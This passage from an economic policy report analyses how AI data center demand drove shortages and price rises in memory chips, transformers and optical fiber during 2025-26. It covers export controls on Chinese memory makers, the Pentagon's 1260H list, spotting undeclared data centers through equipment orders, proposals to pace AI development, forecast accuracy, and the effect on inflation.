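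High prices also enrich Chinese memory makers, which is a slower and probably more important effect. CXMT's revenue grew by about 130% in 2025 to nearly $8 billion, according to Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026). If it sold the same quantity in 2026 and its prices followed TrendForce's index, its revenue would reach around $30 billion, more than the cost of a new memory factory. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main maker of NAND, is preparing to go public, and investors will probably pay more for its shares during a boom.

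The boom did not start China's expansion, though. CXMT's capacity grew from 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to 290,000 at the end of 2025, according to CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working*. Most of that growth came before memory prices jumped, so state support and the wish to replace foreign suppliers must have been the main reasons. High prices matter more for what CXMT builds next. Money helps CXMT less than it would help Micron, because export controls restrict the advanced machines CXMT can buy.

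The HBM ban affects buyers of other memory by changing what CXMT makes. Borecraft reports that CXMT is moving about 20% of its capacity, or 60,000 wafers a month, to HBM. Without the ban, Huawei could buy its HBM in South Korea and CXMT could use those wafers for phone and laptop memory, though the South Korean suppliers would then have less HBM for other customers.

Buyers who can't get enough memory also press for exceptions, as Apple has done for Chinese chips. Kong, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, expects foreign orders, state investment and rules favoring local suppliers to form a "self-reinforcing cycle" (quoted in an article republished by Senator Banks's office, 2026). Apple's orders would mostly be for ordinary memory, but they would help fund a company that also makes HBM.

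China has the leverage in some markets. It dominates production of both optical fiber and the germanium that fiber contains. In December 2024, a day after Washington announced the HBM controls, China banned germanium exports to the United States. It suspended the ban about a year later. The fiber shortage would make a new Chinese restriction more damaging, just as the HBM shortage strengthens the American controls.

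### The Pentagon list that disappeared

On February 13, 2026, the Pentagon published an updated version of its "1260H" list, which names companies it considers linked to China's military. The update added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, but removed CXMT and YMTC. The Pentagon withdrew the list within an hour, according to Kuo. Caixin Global's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026) reports that the list then reappeared and the Pentagon withdrew it again.

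The Pentagon gave no reason in its letter asking to withdraw the notice, Martina and Alper of Reuters reported. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, hoped officials had asked for this because removing the two memory makers was a mistake. Kuo noted that a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping was planned for April. YMTC had also sued the Pentagon in December 2025 to get off the list. The memory shortage may have played a part in the original decision to remove the two companies, but there is no public evidence that it did.

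In June the Pentagon reissued the list with the memory makers CXMT and YMTC back on it. The list now names 188 companies, according to TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026). Sobolik, of the conservative Hudson Institute, welcomed the decision to restore the two companies.

Being on the list does not stop a company from buying American equipment or selling to Apple. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Pentagon has generally been unable to buy directly from listed companies since June 30, 2026, and from June 30, 2027, it also cannot buy products that contain their goods. Removing CXMT and YMTC from the list would have left export controls on them in place, because YMTC is on the Commerce Department's Entity List and CXMT faces a separate rule on exports for advanced chipmaking.

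Removal would still have made Apple's request easier to defend and let defense suppliers use the cheapest new source of memory. As things stand, the 2027 deadline will push any contractor whose products contain Chinese memory back into the market that three companies dominate.

### Putting domestic buyers first

Senator Moreno and the trade groups representing carmakers and device makers want the government to make sure American buyers get enough memory. But the hyperscalers are American too, so a rule that put American customers ahead of foreign ones would favor Amazon over Xiaomi but would not help Ford when Amazon wants the same chips. To help carmakers, the government would have to rank buyers by industry rather than by country.

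Washington would also have little domestic supply to allocate. CSIS reports that Micron makes less than 2% of its memory in the United States and hopes to raise this to 10% over the next decade. An order that applied only to American factories would redirect very few chips. Washington could press Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix to redirect output from their Asian factories, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have their own carmakers and phone makers to supply. If those countries responded with similar rules, American buyers could end up with less.

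Giving American buyers priority for AI processors is more practical, since Nvidia and AMD are American companies. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks proposed in 2025, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill, but the final law left it out. The January 2026 licensing policy has a similar aim. It requires exporters to certify that the American market has enough of the chip, and it limits total sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

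Rules that give American customers priority for chips restrict exports more when chips are scarce and less when they are plentiful. This protects those customers, but it's a strange way to manage a security risk, because a chip is just as useful to a foreign army when supply is plentiful. A fixed limit on what China can buy would be more suitable if security is the aim.

Giving American AI companies priority would also concentrate computing power in the United States. That could make it easier for American regulators to oversee AI development, if the government chose to. Priority for these companies would not help the universities and small companies that Sastry and colleagues hoped better allocation could serve.

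### Finding data centers through equipment orders

Governments might also use component orders to find large undeclared data centers. Sastry and colleagues suggest that the cooling, networking and energy equipment around AI chips can help estimate how much computing power a company or country has. An AI data center needs transformers, and perhaps turbines, long before its chips arrive. Shortages give governments earlier warning, because builders have to order this equipment years ahead.

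The method can only work for very large sites. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, so the 760 chips that trigger the November 2026 rule would need a little over one megawatt. A single large pad-mounted transformer could supply two such sites. The 2023 executive order set its threshold at a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. That cluster would need around 150 megawatts and at least 50 of the same transformers, and a manufacturer would notice an order of that size.

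The table compares what each component could do for a government, using the market structure described in earlier sections.

| Component | Who could cut off supply | Main buyers outside AI | Value as a sign of an AI data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | United States, South Korea | Few | High |
| Large gas turbines | United States, Germany, Japan | Power companies | Moderate, but only for sites with their own power plants |
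| Large transformers | No single country | Utilities, factories | Low |
| Bend-resistant fiber | China | Broadband companies, armies | Very low |

Ordinary industry would cause many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 projects a year order power equipment on this scale, and five of them are undeclared AI data centers. If a screening system flags 90% of the undeclared data centers and 5% of the other projects, it will flag four or five data centers and about 50 ordinary projects. If inspectors then check each flagged site and wrongly suspect one in ten of the ordinary projects, they are left with about five false alarms and four real cases.

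That would be good enough in a country that allows inspections, but much less useful abroad, where analysts might have only satellite images. A chip factory or an ordinary cloud data center also buys transformers, backup generators and large cooling systems, so several suspicious orders from the same buyer are weaker evidence than they seem. Fiber orders are especially poor evidence because armies and broadband companies buy so much fiber.

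Shortages also create false alarms, because some developers reserve transformers for data centers they will never build. An analyst who counted every reservation as a future data center would greatly overestimate how many would be built.

A government could reduce these errors by asking turbine and transformer makers who their customers are. China could still avoid the system by buying from its own manufacturers, which make transformers in large numbers. Tracking AI chips and HBM directly would produce fewer false alarms. Equipment orders are probably most useful for checking whether a country's declared number of chips is plausible.

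### Slowing AI down

The main proposals to slow AI development in 2026 do not rely on component shortages. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. These measures apply to developers and their training runs, so they would work the same way if memory were cheap.

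Hardware could still help to enforce such rules, especially on companies abroad. Sastry and colleagues discuss two ways to slow AI by limiting chips directly. One is a yearly quota on the number of AI chips that manufacturers make. It would raise chip prices, discourage new factories and leave sellers to decide who gets the chips. It would also help other buyers of memory, because a quota that halved HBM production would free enough wafers to increase the supply of ordinary DRAM by about 15%.

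Under the other option, a government or group of governments would buy most advanced AI chips for a reserve and release them at a chosen pace. In one example, the reserve fills half of each order immediately and keeps the rest for at least six months. If AI processors take 39% of the four largest hyperscalers' spending in 2026, as in Bernstein's cost breakdown, these companies will buy about $285 billion of them that year. The reserve would hold back about $71 billion of chips every six months. If the chips last six years, the reserve would lose about $6 billion of value on each batch unless it rented the chips out for safer uses in the meantime. Sastry and colleagues also worry about giving so much power to whoever runs the reserve.

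The current shortage probably limits how many AI servers the world can build, much like an unplanned quota. But it's a poor way to slow the most advanced developers, because the biggest buyers have long-term agreements that make them among the last to run short.

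## Forecasting the side effects of AI growth

A carmaker that wants memory for 2028, or a government that wants a new missile factory, has to place orders before a shortage shows up in prices. Both therefore depend on forecasts, as does anyone estimating how fast AI can grow. Most of these forecasts start from the electricity that new data centers will draw. They have been fairly good at identifying which parts may run short but poor at predicting prices.

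### From gigawatts to a price

A forecaster estimates how much data center capacity, in gigawatts, builders will finish in a year and multiplies it by the number of parts each gigawatt needs. The forecaster then adds other buyers' demand and subtracts what factories can make to get the shortfall. Dividing the shortfall, as a percentage of output, by the elasticity of demand gives a price increase.

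For example, Wood Mackenzie expects builders to add about 21 gigawatts a year until 2030 and hyperscalers to need 9,395 pad-mounted transformers in 2030, or roughly 440 per gigawatt. At that rate, 21 gigawatts require 9,240 transformers. If other buyers want 20,000 and factories can make 25,000, total demand is 29,240, which exceeds output by 4,240 units, or 17%. With a demand elasticity of 0.4, the price rises by about 42%. The table shows how the result changes if one input is wrong.

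| Change to one input | Shortfall (units) | Price rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,240 | 42% |
| 20% fewer gigawatts, or 20% fewer transformers per gigawatt | 2,392 | 24% |
| 10% more factory output | 1,740 | 16% |
| Demand elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.4 | 4,240 | 85% |

The shortfall is the small difference between demand and supply, which are both large, so a modest error in estimating either one changes the forecast price a lot. Four modest errors that push the forecast in the same direction would make it almost useless.

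Errors of this kind happen at every step. Developers announce far more gigawatts of data center capacity than they build, and a finished building may still lack computers. In the spring of 2026, a shortage of server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run alongside AI chips, slowed the assembly of servers. American cloud companies kept receiving memory, and their inventories of it grew, according to TrendForce.

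The number of parts per gigawatt also changes. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026) reports that AI servers are moving from about one CPU for every four AI processors toward one for each, because AI agents need more general-purpose computing. Each CPU needs its own ordinary DRAM, so a forecast that used the old ratio would have underestimated demand for it.

Forecasts of supply have been too high. In December 2025, IDC expected DRAM supply to grow by 16% in 2026. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that Counterpoint found third-quarter shipments only about 4% higher than a year earlier. One quarter may not represent the whole year, but if the elasticity of demand is 0.4, a 12-point shortfall in supply would raise the price by about 30%.

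The last step of a forecast, estimating prices from a shortfall, is the weakest. Digital Today reports that Counterpoint expected a common server memory module to end 2026 at about twice its early 2025 price. In August, TrendForce estimated that server DRAM contract prices had risen 64% in the second half of 2025 and would rise about 270% in 2026, to about six times their mid-2025 level. According to TechInsights' *The Ceiling Became the Floor* (2026), prices in the first quarter of 2026 had already passed the "AI Stretch Case", which analysts had treated as the highest possible.

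### Forecasts and outcomes

TrendForce's forecasts are the easiest to check, because it predicts the contract price of conventional DRAM every quarter and often reports the outcome. Its *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) raised the first-quarter forecast when a third of the quarter had passed. Its *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) gave the outcome for that quarter and a forecast for the next. TrendForce also forecasts the industry's revenue. I-Connect007 reported the early 2026 revenue forecast, which TrendForce (2026) raised in May.

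| Forecaster | Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | DRAM price, October–December 2025 | +8–13%, then +18–23% | +45–50% |
| TrendForce | DRAM price, January–March 2026 | +55–60%, then +90–95% | +93–98% |
| TrendForce | DRAM price, April–June 2026 | +58–63% | About +60–65%, inferred from revenue |
| TrendForce | DRAM price, July–September 2026 | +13–18% | +13–18%, TrendForce's own estimate |
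| TrendForce | DRAM price, October–December 2026 | +10–15% | Not yet known |
| TrendForce | DRAM revenue, 2026 | $404 billion, then $619 billion | $444 billion in nine months |
| IDC | Phone shipments, 2026 | –2.9% or –5.2% | –4.1% in the first quarter, –22% in the third |
| IDC | PC shipments, 2026 | –4.9% or –8.9% | No full-year count yet |
| Wood Mackenzie | US transformer deficits, 2025 | Power 30%, step-up 47%, distribution 10% | No direct measure |

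TrendForce's price forecasts for the winter of 2025–26 were far too low, but its later forecasts were about right. The largest quarterly price increase on record before that winter was around 35%, according to I-Connect007, so past increases gave forecasters little reason to predict 50%, let alone 95%. Forecasting probably became easier once prices stopped accelerating.

The second-quarter outcome is an inference. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports that shipments grew only modestly that quarter. HBM prices were weak in 2026, so ordinary DRAM prices must have risen slightly more than the average.

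The annual revenue forecast was less accurate. DRAM makers' revenue passed the first figure within nine months. The second figure would be right only if their revenue fell by almost 10% in the last quarter, even though prices are still rising.

### Did DRAM rise 15% or 40% in the third quarter?

Some outlets reported in October that DRAM contract prices had risen about 40% in the third quarter, more than twice TrendForce's figure. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) gives that number and about 80% for the second quarter, without specifying which kinds of DRAM they cover. It credits TrendForce, which was itself citing other reports. TrendForce's news service is separate from its research team, so the 40% may well be a figure the news service passed on, not a result of TrendForce's own survey.

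The 13–18% and 40% figures probably measure different things. Price ceilings limit the price of nearly half of purchases, so an average rise of 13–18% could mean as much as 26–36% for everyone else. *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reports that suppliers had signaled a similar increase of around 30%. The 40% could describe buyers without agreements, or one supplier's customers. Evertiq reports that SK Hynix's DRAM revenue grew by 43% that quarter, while Micron's grew by 10%.

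It is very unlikely to be the market average. Counterpoint's figures, a 369% rise in revenue on 4% more shipments, imply that the average price of DRAM was about 4.5 times as high as a year earlier. Multiplying TrendForce's quarterly increases gives about 5.4 times for conventional DRAM, and replacing those for the middle two quarters of 2026 with 80% and 40% gives about 7.3 times. To compare these two multiples with Counterpoint's, they need to be adjusted to include HBM. If HBM was a quarter of revenue at the start and its price stayed the same, they become about 4.3 and 5.7, so TrendForce's own increases match Counterpoint's figures much better.

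### Phones and transformers

IDC presented its figures as downside scenarios and kept its official forecast unchanged, but even the pessimistic scenario, a 5.2% fall, was too mild for phones. IDC counted 289.7 million phones in the first quarter of 2026, about 12 million fewer than a year earlier, according to I-Connect007's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026). Third-quarter shipments were 72 million lower than a year earlier. If the other two quarters of 2025 were about as large as the first and third, a 5.2% fall would be only 65 million phones over the whole year. The scenario could then hold only if shipments grew in the other two quarters.

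However, IDC was right about the timing. It predicted that sellers would stock up before prices rose and that late 2025 would look better than expected. TrendForce later reported that PC shipments had followed this pattern.

Wood Mackenzie's deficit estimates are much harder to check, because nobody can observe a deficit directly. Prices and waiting times can be observed, and the waits don't fit the estimates very well. If suppliers could meet only 70% of the year's orders for power transformers, the other 30% would take them about 22 more weeks to make, so waits should have grown by that much over the year. A 47% deficit in step-up transformers should have added about 46 weeks. But average waits for both hardly changed between 2024 and mid-2025. EEPower reports that waits for distribution transformers, which were supposedly 10% short, had fallen to 30 weeks from more than 100 in 2023.

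Some buyers must have given up or cancelled projects, or else the demand estimate included transformers that nobody had ordered. The transformer deficit may be a fair measure of how many units buyers wanted, but it doesn't reliably predict how long the next buyer will wait.

### Did anyone foresee drones and data centers competing for fiber?

No forecast published before 2026 seems to have linked AI growth to a fiber shortage. In January 2026 the head of Corning, a company that could see fiber demand as well as anyone, still thought the world had enough fiber.

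It was public knowledge by mid-2025 that Russia had been using fiber-guided drones in large numbers for almost a year and that data center orders were growing quickly. But an analyst who calculated how much fiber the drones used might well have dismissed their effect on demand, because Ukraine's deliveries at the time would have used roughly 9 million km a year, less than 2% of world output. The much higher estimate for Russia appeared only in early 2026.

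Prices were no warning either. They had just hit a record low, and many factories had idle capacity. A forecaster would have needed to know how quickly stocks were falling and that both groups wanted the same bend-resistant grade. The gigawatt method would have missed both facts because it uses total fiber demand and total capacity.

### Why the same mistakes recur

Buyers in a shortage order more than they need. In early 2026, most phone and PC brands could secure only 50–70% of the memory they had planned to buy that year, according to TrendForce News. If brands that expected to receive 60% of what they ordered raised their orders enough to get the full amount they needed, suppliers' order books would overstate demand by two-thirds, and the extra orders would disappear as soon as supply improved. Forecasters can't easily correct for this, because buyers won't admit to it while they are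 still negotiating.

Forecasters also underestimate how often unrelated shocks coincide. The memory shortage hit PC makers just as customers were replacing computers because Microsoft was ending support for Windows 10. A forecaster can reasonably leave out any one unlikely event. But if five unrelated events each have a 15% chance of happening in a given year, a forecast that leaves out all five will miss at least one of them in 56% of years.

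During 2026, cloud companies and server makers began to replace 96- and 128-gigabyte memory modules with 32- and 64-gigabyte ones, partly to save money. A forecast that ignored this substitution and held memory per server constant would overstate memory demand and miss the extra demand for small modules.

Forecasts also change how buyers behave. In the spring of 2026 memory makers gave customers their first estimates of 2027 supply, and TrendForce calculated that the supply of server modules would grow by only 15–20%. It noted that even buyers with enough memory for the rest of 2026 now had a strong reason to stock up. A forecast of scarcity in 2027 can thus raise prices in 2026. If buyers stockpile enough in response, the 2027 shortage can also turn out milder than forecast.

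Something similar has already happened to storage drives. PC makers bought so many in the first half of 2026 that by the third quarter they resisted further price increases, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026).

### What expensive parts do to AI spending

AI companies also pay more for the parts they make scarce. If memory takes up a share *s* of a fixed budget and its price rises by a fraction *p*, the same equipment costs 1 + *sp* times as much, and the budget buys 1 ÷ (1 + *sp*) of what it did before. TrendForce estimates that memory makes up 47% of the largest cloud companies' spending in 2026. At that share, a 30% rise in memory prices would make the same equipment 14% more expensive, so the budget would buy about 12% less.

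The loss depends on memory's share of the budget. It would be about 8% if the share were only 30%, and about 17% if it were 68%, which is TrendForce's doubtful forecast for 2027. A 30% price rise is not extreme, since TrendForce thinks HBM contract prices could rise by 70–140% in 2027.

Companies can limit the drop in the number of systems they can buy by putting less memory in each one. If they cut memory per system by 10%, they can buy about 7% fewer systems on the same budget instead of 12% fewer, though each system may run some models more slowly. They can also raise their budgets, as Amazon did, which maintains their own purchases and pushes prices higher for everyone else.

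Higher memory prices may already account for much of the growth in AI spending in 2026. TrendForce expects the cloud companies' capital spending to grow by 98% that year. Suppose the memory they buy, including HBM and chips under older contracts, costs on average three times as much as in 2025. That is a guess, and probably a low one for ordinary server memory. The 47% of the budget that goes to memory would then have cost about 16% of the budget at 2025 prices, and the whole purchase about 69%. Measured at 2025 prices, spending would have grown by about 36%, and the rest of the increase would go to memory makers through higher prices.

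### Component limits in forecasts to 2030

Studies of how far AI can grow mostly focus on whether there will be enough chips and power, and give less coverage to what they will cost. The best known, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), examined power, chip manufacturing, training data and the delays in moving data between processors. It concluded that a developer could probably train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, as big a step up from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. Power and chips were the tightest limits, and the bottlenecks for chips were HBM and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors. The study estimated that the computing power available for training in 2030 would be between 20 million and 400 million H100 equivalents, a range wide enough to cover most of the errors described above.

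A later Epoch AI report, *What Will AI Look Like in 2030?* (2025), also forecast that growth would continue and would require hundreds of billions of dollars and several gigawatts of power.

The 2024 study needs updating. It treats HBM as a specialized bottleneck, which was reasonable then, but by 2026 ordinary DRAM was scarce too. The timing of the power limit is also clearer, because a gas turbine reserved in July 2026 will arrive in 2031, too late to supply power in 2030. A company has to start a new memory factory by about 2027 for it to add much to supply by 2030. Meanwhile, forecasts of construction have risen. Wood Mackenzie expects 110 gigawatts of data centers in the United States by 2030, and Brookings projects even more over a slightly longer period.

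Higher prices alone would delay AI less than they would hurt phone makers. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a one-time loss of 12% of computing power sets a developer back by about five weeks, and a loss of 31%, as in the example of 2026 spending, by about three months. The delay would grow if prices kept rising every year, and would be longer for developers that cannot raise their budgets. A physical shortage of turbines or clean rooms is a more serious limit, because developers can't quickly solve it by spending more.

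### How much this adds to inflation

Central banks have published few estimates of how much component shortages add to general inflation, but DRAM revenue gives a rough upper limit. DRAM makers took in about $154 billion in 2025. If their revenue in the last quarter of 2026 is at least as high as in the third, they will take in around $640–665 billion in 2026, or roughly $500 billion more. Data centers buy 50–70% of memory chips, according to estimates cited by CSIS, so other buyers would pay $150–250 billion of the increase. World output is about $120 trillion, so if makers of phones, cars and computers passed all of that on to their customers, the general price level would rise by 0.1–0.2%.

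That is a one-time rise in the price level, which would show up as inflation for about a year. The figure leaves out NAND, which would raise it, and the higher prices hyperscalers may later charge cloud customers. Manufacturers have also accepted lower profits rather than pass on the full increase, as Cisco did, which lowers the figure.

Fiber has a small effect. Even if buyers worldwide paid the mid-2026 Chinese spot price for a combined 570 million km, they would spend less than $8 billion more than at January 2025 prices. Electricity could matter more to households than either, depending on how regulators divide the costs.

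AI growth can have little effect on general inflation and still hurt particular people, such as buyers of $100 phones when memory gets more expensive. Central banks have no tool for making DRAM cheaper, and an interest rate high enough to slow data center construction would also discourage chipmakers and transformer makers from building the factories that would end the shortage.

### What gave early warning

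Falling inventories were the earliest signal in both memory and fiber. DRAM suppliers' inventories had fallen sharply by July 2025, months before contract prices rose steeply. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) reported in November that suppliers' inventories were almost gone. Fiber inventories had probably also fallen a lot before CRU's price index moved much.

On October 22, 2025, TrendForce reported that DRAM spot prices were surging. A week later, it still forecast that contract prices would rise 18–23% that quarter, less than half the actual increase.

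Suppliers' price demands were a useful guide to memory prices in 2025 but misleading in 2026. TrendForce News' *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Lift Memory Prices Up to 30%* (2025) described talks about long-term supply deals and price increases above the forecast that TrendForce published six days later. In July 2026 suppliers were again asking for about 30%, although Read (2026), in *Samsung Reportedly Seeks Up to 20% 3Q26 DRAM Price Increase*, reported a lower figure for Samsung, and the average came out at 13–18%. Suppliers' demands are a better guide when customers have little stock, and by then the American cloud companies had built up stocks and many had price ceilings.

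For transformers, waiting time was a better signal than price. The average wait had more than doubled by 2024, before most of the public debate about AI's demand for power.

Indicators such as falling inventories look reliable partly because people picked them after the shortages had happened. Inventories also fall in ordinary upturns that end without a crisis, and nobody seems to have counted the false alarms. Suppliers' inventories are easier to track than their customers'. Memory sitting unused at a cloud company counts as demand until the company stops ordering, so the start of a shortage is easier to spot than its end.
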